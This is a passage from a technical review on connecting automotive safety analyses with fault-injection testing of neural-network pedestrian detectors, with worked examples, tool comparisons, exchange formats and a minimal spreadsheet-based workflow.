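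The simulation leaves out hardware and software faults, so its total would not include the memory fault in the worked example or a flipped weight that only matters at dusk. Werling and colleagues handle these faults separately under ISO 26262, with failure rates for hardware and strict development processes for software. They argue that the three channels stop an error in any one channel from affecting the car's reaction.

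### When the simulator is wrong

The main objection to all of these estimates is that a simulator's errors carry over into every factor it is used to measure. If simulated tyres grip better than real ones, the 36% in the worked example might be 60% on real roads. More runs won't fix this. A million runs would give 36.0% with a margin of 0.1 percentage points, even if the true figure were 60%. The errors also multiply. If simulated glare causes half as many misses as real glare, and a miss leads to a crash half as often in simulation as on the road, the estimated hazard rate will be a quarter of the true rate.

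Researchers in the field accept much of this. Putze and colleagues call the validity of the simulations debatable in an earlier study that multiplied exposure, severity and controllability to estimate risk. Fei and colleagues warn that simulations with ideal sensors make a car look safer than it is.

One reply is to simulate fewer of the factors. Werling and colleagues measure detection distances on a test track and record the raw sensor data, so they can run each new software version on the same recordings. They simulate the car's reaction with a simple braking model, and propose repeating some of the simulated cases with the real vehicle. After release, BMW monitors its customers' cars for behaviour that the model did not predict. Werling and colleagues report that everything is within expected norms, but publish no figures.

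Developers can also make pessimistic assumptions wherever they are unsure, but Werling and colleagues caution that these don't always produce a pessimistic result. For example, a model in which the detector reports every object late will overstate collisions with pedestrians but may understate needless braking. Simulation is more reliable for comparing two versions of a planner, since some of the error affects both equally. Such a comparison helps a developer choose between them, but an acceptance criterion in injuries per hour requires an absolute figure.

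A team can correct the simulated probability directly by repeating some runs on a track, provided that it repeats safe runs as well as hazardous ones. In the worked example, suppose the team repeats 50 of the 360 hazardous runs with a dummy pedestrian, and 40 are hazardous again. It also repeats 50 of the 640 safe runs, and 5 turn out to be hazardous. The corrected probability is 0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.352, close to the simulated 0.36. If the team had repeated only the hazardous runs, it would have calculated 0.288 and concluded that the simulator was too pessimistic. The FADE team repeated only hazardous runs on a physical car, so its tests couldn't reveal hazards that the simulator had missed.

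The number of track tests also limits what the team can conclude from many safe simulations. Suppose the team repeats 50 of the 1,000 safe runs from outside the crossings on the track, and all 50 are safe. By the same calculation as before, up to 5.8% of such runs could be hazardous in reality. Without other evidence that the simulator is accurate, the team can claim only this 5.8% upper bound, not the 0.3% bound from the simulations.

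## Why the tools rarely connect

BMW's developers use their risk estimates to change the system and revise earlier ratings, but most fault injection studies end with a list of crashes or corrupted outputs. For conventional parts, engineers have built tools that take faults from a safety analysis, inject them and feed the results back into it.

### Linked tools for conventional parts

*Early Safety Assessment of Automotive Systems Using Sabotage Simulation-Based Fault Injection Framework* (Juez, Amparan and colleagues, 2017) describes Sabotage, a tool that tests an automated steering system in a vehicle simulator. Engineers turn each function's failure modes, such as a steering command that never arrives, into entries in a fault list, each with a location, form, duration and trigger. One entry freezes the car's satellite position reading for 150 milliseconds from a certain point on a bend.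 Sabotage inserts the fault into the model of the control software, simulates the bend with and without it, and compares the two runs.

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.9 metres, so the car can stray (3.5 − 1.9)/2 = 0.8 metres to either side of its path before it leaves the lane, which counts as a failure. The team used this limit to find the fault tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs. The 0.87 seconds in the harder pedestrian example serve much the same purpose. The team then entered its results in a hazard table for a car on a bend at up to 45 km/h.

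| Function that fails | Time allowed for detecting the fault | Fault tolerant time interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 70 ms | 196 ms |
| Trajectory controller | 114 ms | 250 ms |
| Behavioural planner | 123 ms | 327 ms |

Juez and colleagues conclude that the car needs redundant steering. For the other two functions, they suggest a reduced mode might be enough while the driver takes back control. No driver can do that in a third of a second, so the reduced mode would have to keep the car in its lane until the driver has control. Engineers make the link to the analysis by following a procedure, since the team left a connection to safety-analysis software for future work.

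Chipmakers have automated more of this. They use an extended FMEA called failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), which also records each failure mode's share of the part's failures and how many of those failures a safety mechanism catches. *DECISIVE* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for a circuit that generates a clock signal.

| Failure mode | Share of failures | Violates the safety goal | Safety mechanism | Failures caught |
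|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock too slow | 40.1% | Directly | Watchdog timer | 70% |
| Clock too fast | 28.7% | Indirectly | None | 0% |
| Irregular clock | 31.2% | Directly | Two processor cores that check each other | 99% |

Uncaught failures that directly violate the goal make up 0.401 × 0.30 + 0.312 × 0.01 = 12.3% of the total. The design therefore handles 87.7% of failures, just short of the 90% that ISO 26262 requires for level B. If fault injection then showed that the watchdog catches 80% of slow clocks instead of 70%, the figure would rise to 91.7% and the design would pass.

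At the chipmaker Infineon, Chaari, Ecker and colleagues, in *Efficient Exploration of Safety-Relevant Systems Through a Link Between Analysis and Simulation*, automated this exchange and presented it at DVCon, a chip-design conference. Their method has five steps:

1. A program converts the FMEDA from a spreadsheet into structured data, with a separate record for each part, failure mode and safety mechanism.
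2. It matches these records to elements of the simulated chip by name or identification number.
3. An engineer adds the values to inject and the times, or derives some of them from data on how people use the system.
4. The program generates a fault library, and the simulator injects the faults.
5. The measured coverage goes back into the FMEDA.

Chaari and colleagues report that this removed up to 60% of the manual tasks in analysing one processor, a figure that comes from the company itself.

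DECISIVE, a design method with software called SAME, uses a similar loop. SAME reads failure modes and rates from a reliability model, which might record that 30% of failed resistors are open circuits and 70% are short circuits. It injects each failure into a circuit model, runs the simulation, and compares the voltage or current with the earlier reading. If the difference exceeds a threshold, SAME marks the failure mode as safety-related in an FMEA table. Users can also link a failure mode to an entry in the hazard log, but this classification depends only on the sensor reading.

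### What changes with a trained network

These tools rely on named failure modes, known failure rates, a definition of correct output, and behaviour that stays the same between releases. A pedestrian detector meets some of these conditions better than others.

Naming the failure modes is the smallest problem, because the errors in the object list already have names. Once an analyst has calculated the duration and distance, Sabotage's fault list could include "pedestrian omitted for 2 seconds, starting at 40 metres" almost as easily as a frozen satellite position.

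Fault rates are harder to find, and they can go out of date even for hardware. Meta (2025) reports that silent data corruption, often due to defects in the silicon, now affects about one device in a thousand in its data centres. Engineers had previously reduced bit flips from radiation to about one fault per million devices, so anyone who relied on that older rate would have underestimated the problem by a factor of a thousand. Meta's figure doesn't apply to cars, which use different chips in different conditions.

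For the detector, even the shares in the FMEDA table change with where the car drives and with the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian. If a developer lowers that threshold, the network misses fewer pedestrians but reports more phantoms.

The definition of correct output causes a less obvious problem. Tools for conventional parts usually treat the fault-free run as correct. Neural network researchers do the same, and *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* describes fault injection as a comparison with such a "golden reference". This works for bit flips if the fault-free network gives the right answer.

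In low sun, however, the intact detector already misses the pedestrian. A tester who corrupts a weight and compares the two runs gets the same object list twice and records that the fault had no effect, although the car hits her in both runs. FADE avoids one form of this mistake by skipping scenarios where the fault-free car breaks a rule. This is sensible for measuring a fault's effect, but the skipped scenarios may include the cases that ISO 21448 covers.

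A simulator provides the pedestrian's true position, so a tester can compare the object list with the true scene. Someone still has to decide how large a position error or how late a detection is acceptable. A designer can usually look up the tolerance for a voltage, but the tolerance for a detector depends on the car's speed and how the planner uses the object list.

Retraining undermines the last assumption. A resistor in next year's model can still fail open or short, but retraining can change every weight in the detector. Matching by name, as in Infineon's method, could then fail without anyone noticing. The program would still find a match for the tenth weight in layer 12, but that weight might now do something quite different. The developer would also have to repeat all the computation behind a ranking such as TIARA's. When conventional software changes, engineers can often limit the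 new analysis to the affected modules.

The vehicle-level results stay valid longer. If the car's speed, brakes and planner don't change, neither does the longest tolerable gap in detection, even when the weights change. A link based on the object list should therefore need fewer updates than one based on individual weights.

### Ten tools side by side

The table compares ten of the tools and experiments from earlier sections. "Not described" means that the published description does not cover the point, so the developers may have done more than they published.

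| Tool or experiment | Where the fault enters | Where the fault model comes from | Vehicle simulated? | Verdict refers to a named hazard? | Results return to the analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorchALFI | Weights or intermediate values | Tester's settings | No | No, corrupted outputs | Not described |
| TIARA | Weights | A flip of the most significant bit in every weight | Yes | Partly, lane departures but also acceleration | Not described |
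| AVFI | Camera images, network or commands | Developers' own list | Yes | No, traffic violations | Not described |
| Ceccarelli and Secci | Camera images | FMEA-style analysis of cameras | Yes | Not described | Partly, misbehaviour for each failure mode |
| FADE | Camera images and lidar data | FMEA | Yes | No, four driving rules | Not described |
| Nascimento and colleagues | Object data sent to the controller | Six error types with plausible causes | Yes | No, collisions and distances | Not described |
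| Rubaiyat and colleagues | Sensor data and perception outputs | Handwritten library, with triggers from STPA | Yes | Yes, three hazards | Not described |
| DriveFI | Variables in the driving software | List of 41 fault types | Yes | Partly, two built-in hazards | Not described |
| Oakes and colleagues | Speed signal | Engineer picks the signal, a program picks the value | Yes | Partly, severity and controllability classes | Yes, as suggested ratings |
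| MoSAFE | Object list | Backward analysis from dangerous behaviour | Yes | Yes, failure to stop behind a stationary vehicle | Partly, a measured limit on missed frames |

Nine of the ten simulate a vehicle, so a lack of simulated driving can't be the main reason for the gap. The last column is the weakest, with only one clear "yes", for Oakes and colleagues, whose cruise control had no learned perception.

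Several of these teams started from a safety analysis and obtained results that could have improved it. FADE's camera faults came from an FMEA, and the tests showed which of them Apollo tolerated. An analyst could use this to change the order in which the team fixes them. The OpenPilot experiment showed how much the cruise control relied on radar. An analyst could record that dependence in the STPA, so that a team that later removed the radar would know which scenario to reopen.

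### Injected faults and real failures

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* examines a gap nearer the start of the chain, between the failures that occur in AI systems and the faults that tools can inject. The 2024 version draws on 160 papers and code repositories, and a January 2026 revision counts 142 studies. The survey divides an AI system into six layers. For each layer, it lists the known kinds of failure and the faults that existing tools can inject, then compares the two lists. The table shows the number of entries in the 2024 version.

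| Layer | Kinds of failure | Kinds that at least one tool can inject |
|---|---|---|
| Service that users access | 9 | 7 |
| Model and its training | 10 | 10 |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | 6 | 2 |
| Toolkit that connects the framework to the chips | 11 | 6 |
| Platform that manages data and computing jobs | 11 | 5 |
| Hardware, networks and servers | 10 | 6 |

Tools can inject 36 of the 57 kinds of failure, or 63%. The share of real failures they can reproduce may differ, because this count gives rare and common kinds equal weight. In one study that the survey cites, running out of graphics memory accounted for 65% of the failures specific to deep learning, yet none of the listed hardware-layer tools can inject it.

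A tool also counts as covering a failure if it can inject something of that kind, however crudely. The researchers warn that most tools for graphics processors imitate hardware faults in software or simulation, which may not match the physical process. They also note that most tools inject one fault in one layer, whereas real systems can have several faults at once.

Only part of this applies to driving. Bit flips can affect a car's computer as well as a server, but a failed link between servers in a training cluster will not make a car miss a pedestrian. The gaps in configuration and code are more relevant. Swapped colour channels are a configuration or code defect, and the survey found no tool for configuration faults in either the service or the framework layer.

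The full coverage of training faults is encouraging. Tools such as DeepCrime can remove part of the training data, change labels or add noise, after which a tester retrains the network and measures the effect. A developer could do the same with the pedestrian detector by removing half of the low-sun images, retraining it and counting how many more pedestrians it misses. Each experiment requires another round of training, which takes a lot of computation for a large detector. But it would let an analyst estimate how much a gap in the data matters, which an audit of the data can't do.

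The survey's layers don't include a vehicle or a road, so mud on the lens and low sun fit only loosely under headings such as noisy data or data that differs from the training set. Even a tool that could inject all 57 kinds of failure would not show which ones make a car hit someone.

### Other explanations for the gap

One common explanation is that different people do the safety analysis and the fault injection. Chaari and colleagues describe this division in the chip industry, where the two teams typically work on separate software platforms. The analysts' spreadsheets can run to thousands of lines, so searching them by hand for places to inject a fault is slow and error-prone. This surely discourages cooperation, but Infineon built its link despite the division. The OpenPilot team did both the STPA and the injection but still described no step that updated the STPA, so having one team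 do both jobs is evidently not enough to connect them.

Secrecy better explains the gap in academic work. Rubaiyat and colleagues had to build a substitute lane detector because OpenPilot's vision software was not open source. A carmaker's HARA can be just as hard for outsiders to obtain, so researchers often define their own hazards and have nobody to send the results to. Open systems such as Apollo let researchers inject faults into real driving software, but researchers still can't update a hazard analysis they can't obtain. Companies that own both the software and the analysis are better placed to link them, and BMW's method suggests that they can. Other companies may have similar links that they don't publish.

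File formats also make the tools hard to connect. The first version of SAME relied heavily on the simulation software Simulink, and Wei and colleagues received many requests to support models from other platforms. They responded with a common modelling language and small scripts that extract data from spreadsheets, Simulink and other sources. But a converter can only transfer what an analyst has written down, so a valid file can still lack the duration that the injector needs.

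Commercial safety-analysis software calls for the same caution. A vendor's claim that its product supports HARA, FMEA and STPA, or connects to a simulator, may be true even if the product doesn't link them completely. A buyer could test the claim with one entry, such as "pedestrian missing for 2 seconds at 40 metres". The product should be able to start a drive with that error, check the drive against the safety goal, and update the original entry with the result. It should also mark the result as out of date when the developer retrains the detector. A product that only stores all the documents in one place makes them easier to find, but the engineer still has to carry out these steps.

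Simulation time explains some of the missing links between chip-level and vehicle-level analysis. Hegde and colleagues had to filter the weight faults first because simulating a drive for each one would have taken decades. Computing demands explain little at higher levels, where Nascimento and colleagues needed only a laptop and Oakes and colleagues produced suggested HARA ratings in minutes. Comparing a few dozen results with a hazard table would add little work to either study.

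Standards probably matter more, because they influence what companies pay engineers to do. For conventional hardware, ISO 26262 calls for fault injection at the higher integrity levels and lists fault models for common components in an annex. Infineon's database combines that list with failure rates from reliability handbooks and records from older projects, so an analyst can start with machine-readable entries.

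ISO/PAS 8800 gives a developer of learned perception much less to start from. A team can therefore write "pedestrian not detected" in its safety analysis and test the detector on thousands of altered images without establishing how long the car can safely go without detecting the pedestrian. The safety analysis and the test report might also use different names for the error.

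## What an integrated workflow would need

An engineer can find the tests for an error if the safety analysis and the test report use the same name for it, but a working link between the two requires more than a shared name. Each requirement below prevents a specific mistake, and most of these mistakes are possible in the experiments described so far.

1. Shared identifiers link the safety goal, the hazard, the unsafe control action, the perception error and the injected fault. Without them, a team can run thousands of tests and still not know which ones concern a given safety goal.
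2. The fault model covers insufficiencies as well as breakdowns. In the earlier example with a memory fault and low sun, a team that modelled only the memory fault would have overlooked two-thirds of the risk.
3. Each error has a duration, a starting point and, if it comes and goes, a pattern. "Pedestrian not detected" covers both a harmless gap of one frame and a fatal gap of two seconds.
4. Recordings of the real detector show that it makes errors like the injected ones. Otherwise developers may protect the planner against long gaps that never occur and leave it exposed to flickering detections that do.
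5. The log of each run proves that the fault took effect. In the OpenPilot experiment, about a third of the guided faults never became active. A team that counted those runs as safe would conclude that the car tolerates 77% of the faults, although it tolerated only 64% of those that became active.
6. The oracle comes from the safety goal. FADE's general driving rules treat a needless stop at a green light like driving through a yellow one. The oracle also has to define "in time". A car that needs 18 metres to stop will hit someone who appears at 10 metres even with a perfect detector, so that collision is no evidence against perception.
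7. Every coverage figure states what it is a share of. "Hazard coverage" often means the share of activated faults that led to a hazard, and a team could reach 100% by injecting one deadly fault and testing nothing else. The share of listed perception errors with at least one valid test would be more useful.
8. Someone writes the results back to the analysis. Otherwise an FMEA that ranks a tilted camera alongside a tilted lidar will stay wrong, whatever FADE's tests found.
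9. The team repeats the affected tests after retraining. Otherwise the evidence describes a network that is no longer in the car.

### One complete record

The table shows one record for the harder version of the running example, in which the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 30 metres ahead. The identifiers, version numbers and test counts are illustrative. The distances and speeds follow from the earlier formula.

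| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | SG-4: The car shall brake in time for a pedestrian in its lane |
| Hazard | H-7: The car holds its speed towards a person in its lane |
| Unsafe control action | U-2: The planner brakes only when the car is too close to stop |
| Cause | C-31: Detector weak in glare (insufficiency), low sun ahead (triggering condition) |
| Perception error | E-12: Pedestrian absent from the object list for 1.2 s after she becomes visible |
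| Longest tolerable gap | 0.87 s |
| Evidence of realism | 400 staged approaches in low sun; gaps of 0.9 s or more in 5 of them, the longest 1.3 s |
| Frequency | Low sun in 3% of crossings |
| Scene | 50 km/h, dry street, parked van, braking at 7 m/s² |
| Trigger | Pedestrian in the lane and visible at 30 m |
| Versions | Detector 7, planner 12, simulator 3, oracle 2 |
| Fault-free run | Car stops 12 m short of her |
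| Requested fault | Delete her from 12 frames, at 10 frames a second |
| Realised fault | 12 frames, confirmed by the object lists before and after the injector |
| Oracle | Fail if the car touches her, provided she was visible at 18 m or more |
| Verdict | Fail: impact at 29 km/h |
| Coverage | Fourth of six planned gap lengths, first of five planned scenes |
| Change | Limit of 40 km/h past parked vehicles in low sun; C-31 stays open |

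The team has to repeat the staged approaches at 40 km/h before it can close the entry for C-31, because the gap may be longer at the lower speed. At 40 km/h the car can tolerate a gap of 1.607 seconds. With the same 1.2-second gap, it stops 4.5 metres short of the pedestrian, and the longest gap in the recordings, 1.3 seconds, is also within the limit. But glare may hide the pedestrian over a fixed stretch of road rather than for a fixed time. A slower car would take longer to cover that stretch, and the 1.3-second gap would grow to 1.3 × 50/40 = 1.625 seconds, just over the limit.

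A hazard rate needs more than this one record, because the risk formula also requires the share of driving spent in such scenes.

### After retraining

Suppose the developer adds images taken in low sun to the training set and retrains the detector, producing version 8. If each field lists the components it depends on, a program can find the outdated fields by comparing version numbers.

The safety goal, the hazard and the unsafe control action remain valid because they describe the car's behaviour. The longest tolerable gap also holds as long as the brakes and the planner stay the same. The run remains valid too, because the injector deleted the pedestrian after the detector had produced its output, so version 7 did not influence the crash.

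The evidence of realism becomes invalid immediately. Version 8 might never lose her for more than 0.2 seconds, or it might lose her for two seconds. The stated cause is doubtful because the new network may cope with glare. The speed limit stays in force, but the team no longer knows whether the car needs it. If the record had concerned a flipped weight, the run would also be invalid.

To renew the evidence, the team can run version 8 on the sensor recordings from the 400 approaches, which total 33 minutes at five seconds each. This works only if the developer kept those recordings out of the training set. If the team finds no gap of 0.9 seconds or more, it can claim with 95% confidence that such gaps occur in at most 0.75% of similar approaches. The team should also look for errors that version 7 never made. Version 8 might detect the pedestrian only intermittently, which a check for long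 gaps alone would miss.

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses both directions of this exchange, with one subclause on safety analysis based on test results and another on retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. Neither is longer than about a page.

Software that updates the safety analysis automatically could still miss that a detector has been retrained. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFT-GT, a toolchain that generates fault trees, with branches for deliberate attacks, from models of a system's components and data flow. In the paper's drone example, the software that decides how the drone should adapt receives the resulting risk values. Retraining a detector changes neither the components nor the data flow, so a fault tree generated only from these would not change.

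### EAST, a working example from robotics

The closest existing example of such records comes from robots that handle objects. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team that built FADE) tested two neural networks that control a simulated two-armed robot. The six tasks included placing a container on a plate and handing a block from one arm to the other.

The team collected 107 reports of safety problems from 15 papers and kept 81 as direct evidence. It grouped them into categories and linked each category to one or more of eight types of fault, such as hiding an object in the camera image, swapping two objects in the instruction, changing the friction of an object or delaying one arm. Two experts reviewed the links.

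Before each run, EAST saves a specification with the task, the network, the category of safety problem, the fault and its settings, and the random seeds. It also saves the versions of the network, simulator and oracle. It then carries out the run and separately checks whether the fault took effect, whether the robot reached the dangerous situation, whether it broke a safety rule, and whether it completed the task. The second check matters because a robot that drops the block early never reaches the handover that the fault was meant to disturb. If EAST can't confirm from the evidence that the fault took effect, it marks the test invalid and doesn't count it as a safe run.

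In the main experiment, each method had 600 tests, split over five repetitions. There were 74 possible combinations of one task, one network and one type of fault.

| | EAST | Random choice of permitted faults | First applicable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tests | 515 | 546 | 600 |
| Safety violations | 182 | 197 | 248 |
| Violations in runs that completed the task | 82 | 93 | 106 |
| Combinations with valid evidence, per repetition | 63 | 53–59 | 12 |
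| Distinct patterns of unsafe behaviour | 27 | 39 | 8 |

A tester who checked only for task completion would have passed 82 of EAST's 182 unsafe runs (45%). In one such run, the injected fault changed the instruction from placing the container on the plate to placing the plate on the container. The robot released an object in the wrong place before completing the original task.

The count of violations also doesn't reflect their severity. In that example, the rule was that the robot must not release the container more than five centimetres off centre, or more than three centimetres too high or low. Breaking this rule hardly endangers anyone, yet it counts as much as a collision would.

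In every repetition, EAST generated tests for all 74 combinations but obtained valid evidence for only 63. In Tian and colleagues' breakdown by fault type, only overridden gripper commands produced invalid tests. That fault applies to 12 combinations, so it probably accounts for most of the 11 without valid evidence. Coverage can therefore reach 85% while one type of fault is barely tested. EAST also covered more combinations than random choice but found fewer failure patterns, 27 compared with 39.

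EAST's safety categories come from the literature, but a version for driving would have to record the carmaker's own safety goals, with their severity and exposure ratings, and how often each cause arises. It would also have to record distances and speeds, because the same gap in detection can be harmless at 40 metres and fatal at 15.

The driving version would also have to judge fault-free runs more strictly, because a car can be dangerous in low sun without any fault, and the oracle has to mark such a run as a failure. EAST reported no safety violations in 600 fault-free runs, but it counts a violation only if the robot met the situation that the fault was meant to create, so this definition may partly explain the result.

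The opposite mistake is to count the fault itself as a violation. In a preliminary experiment, all 200 faults that made one arm release an object too early led to violations, presumably because an early release already breaks a rule. The equivalent in driving would be an oracle that fails every run in which the pedestrian is missing from the object list, even if the car stops in time.

EAST offers little evidence on the last two requirements. The team kept the networks' weights unchanged throughout, and EAST doesn't use test results to revise its categories or choose later tests. Its results do appear repeatable. The team repeated eight selected runs ten times each with different random seeds for the network, and all 80 repetitions showed the same safety-relevant behaviour.

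### What existing formats could carry

A single team can keep such records in its own database, but a carmaker and its suppliers need a format they can exchange. Four existing formats each cover part of the record.

| Format | What it could carry | What a team would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2851 | Safety data on hardware, from a circuit design up to a vehicle function | Triggering conditions, perception errors over time, driving scenes, network versions |
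| ASAM OSI | The true scene and the reported objects, with times | Safety goal, cause, injected fault, verdict |
| ASAM OpenSCENARIO | The scene, the movements of road users and the conditions that start them | Safety goal, cause, realised fault, change to the analysis |
| Open Dependability Exchange metamodel | Hazards, safety requirements, FMEAs and fault trees | Errors frame by frame, simulation runs, effects of retraining |

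IEEE's *Standard for Functional Safety Data Format for Interoperability within the Dependability Lifecycle* (2023) describes data models and database schemas for safety data. IEEE (2021) presented the planned format as an answer to "exchange chaos" among standards, and listed ISO 21448 alongside ISO 26262. But the working group's name refers only to the analysis and verification of chips. A follow-on project, P2851.1, covers radiation tests, vulnerability measurements and base failure rates. The format therefore looks well suited to recording hardware faults such as flipped bits. IEEE doesn't mention triggering conditions or trained networks in its public descriptions, so recording a triggering condition such as low sun would need an extension.

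The Open Simulation Interface (OSI) defines messages that simulators, sensor models and driving functions exchange. It comes from ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle development and testing. OSI's *osi3::SensorData Struct Reference* lists the contents of the message from a simulated sensor, including moving objects, traffic signs and lanes. The message has separate fields for when the measurement took place and when the data became available, so it can represent a late frame. It can also include a copy of the sensor's input.

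A program could work out from such messages that the pedestrian was in the lane but missing from the list for 12 frames. It couldn't tell whether an injector had deleted her or the sensor model had failed to detect her, because the message has no field for an injected fault. ASAM (2024) says that test-specific messages may follow. ASAM's *Current enrollments* also lists a project, recruiting participants until 8 October 2026, on referring to the same object in OSI recordings and in OpenLABEL, ASAM's format for labelling sensor data. That would help a team match a simulated pedestrian to a labelled one, but it wouldn't help them match her to a hazard.

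OpenSCENARIO could hold the scene and the trigger, but an engineer writes the scenario file before the run, so it can't prove that the fault took effect. The Open Dependability Exchange metamodel, which came out of a European research project, covers the hazard analysis. It is a template for safety models that defines types of entry for hazards, failures and requirements, and the links between them.

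A team's record can point to an OSI recording of the run, a scenario file and an entry in the hazard analysis, so the team doesn't have to wait for one format that covers everything. The team only has to define the fields that connect these sources, mainly the identifiers, the duration of the error, the realised fault, the verdict and the versions.

### Can the team trust its tools?

An error in the tools can make a dangerous car look safe. Suppose a converter passes "12 frames" to a simulator that runs at 20 frames a second instead of 10. The gap lasts 0.6 seconds instead of 1.2, the car stops in time, and the record shows a pass. The injector correctly applied the 12 frames it received, so the log of the realised fault looks correct unless it also gives the duration in seconds.

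Clause 11 of ISO 26262 part 8 covers confidence in software tools. The developer considers whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and how likely someone would be to notice the malfunction. If a serious malfunction could go unnoticed, the developer has to qualify the tool, for example by testing it against its requirements. Fault injectors and oracles belong in this assessment even though they never run in the car, because they can fail to reveal a defect. *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022) discusses the same clause for machine learning tools.

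Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 deals separately with frameworks for building networks, such as PyTorch, and with other tools that support the safety work. But ISO states that the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. It therefore offers no specific advice to developers who use a language model to write fault-injection tests, as with FaultGene.

Runs with known outcomes are an easy way to check the workflow. In the harder pedestrian example, the car should stop 12 metres short with no missed frames and hit the pedestrian at about 40 km/h with 15 missed frames. An accurate simulator will differ a little from the simple formula, but a large difference means something in the chain is wrong. The converter in the example would fail this check because 15 frames would last only 0.75 seconds and the car would stop. Tian and colleagues also ran 1,600 controls in which the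 injected change had no effect. Such controls show whether the oracle raises false alarms, and runs with a known crash show whether it misses collisions.

### Combining proof with fault injection

Tests cover only the cases that somebody runs. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a model of a system behaves correctly in every case the model includes. Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023), in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, propose combining the two. They observe that testers rarely reuse what formal analysis reveals during design, and that test results rarely improve the formal design. They see five ways for the methods to support each other:

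- Injection results could improve the FMEAs and fault trees that formal tools generate during design.
- A program could learn a model of the system's normal and faulty behaviour by repeatedly testing it.
- Formal specifications could show which faults are worth injecting.
- Falsification, a search for inputs that violate a specification, could find the limits of safe behaviour, and testers could then inject faults near those limits.
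- A formal specification language could connect the two kinds of work.

For the running example, such a language could express the safety goal as

□(p → d > 0),

where p means that a pedestrian is in the lane after being visible at 18 metres or more, and d is the distance between her and the car. The box means "at all times". A simulator could evaluate this formula as its oracle. A solver could search a model of the car for the shortest detection gap that breaks it, and would find 0.87 seconds. The analysis and the test would then share one definition of safety.

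Early trials were less encouraging. Farooqui and Sangchoolie used a traffic simulator with two cars on a three-lane road 750 metres long. The cars had to reach the end without colliding or exceeding 36 m/s. They translated the simulator's vehicle models for a solver and also tried to learn a model from the simulator's behaviour. Both attempts ran into state-space explosion, in which the number of possible states grows too large to examine. The learning runs often did not finish, and the approach is meant for far more complicated systems.

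The pedestrian example has this problem too. If the detector can either report or miss her in each frame, there are about a million possible patterns over 20 frames and about a trillion over 40. MoSAFE's theorem about interrupted braking avoids the problem, but it covers only the car's motion. So for now, formal methods look more useful for the steps between the object list and the brakes than for the detector itself.

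### The smallest useful version

An engineering manager could reasonably object that all of this takes more work than it is worth. If the developer retrains the detector every month, much of the evidence will be out of date before anyone uses it. Links from individual weights to hazards are the hardest to justify, because retraining invalidates all of them. Converters between four formats would also need maintenance whenever one of them changed.

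The objection is much weaker for the fields that survive retraining, and a small team could start with those. It could take the three safety goals that perception errors threaten most directly and choose two object-list errors for each. An analyst would calculate how long the car can tolerate each error, and a tester would inject it for five durations spanning that limit in each of ten scenes. At the speed of MoSAFE's validation runs, the resulting 300 runs would take 4.5 hours on a desktop computer. Engineers would need much longer to set up the scenes, but they could reuse them.

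A spreadsheet with eight columns is enough for the records: the safety goal, the error and its duration, the trigger, the planner version, the detector version, the realised fault, the verdict and the resulting change. At this stage, the team doesn't need a common exchange format, formal proofs or bit-flip injection. The team can't estimate a hazard rate from these records, and it will miss any error that nobody listed. It could add frequencies once it has to decide which of two hazards to reduce first, and replace the spreadsheet once the list is too long to check by hand.

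The main benefit is a limit the perception team can check on every new network. If version 8 loses the pedestrian for 1.1 seconds in the recordings, the developers know the same day that the car can't safely drive past parked vans at 50 km/h in low sun.
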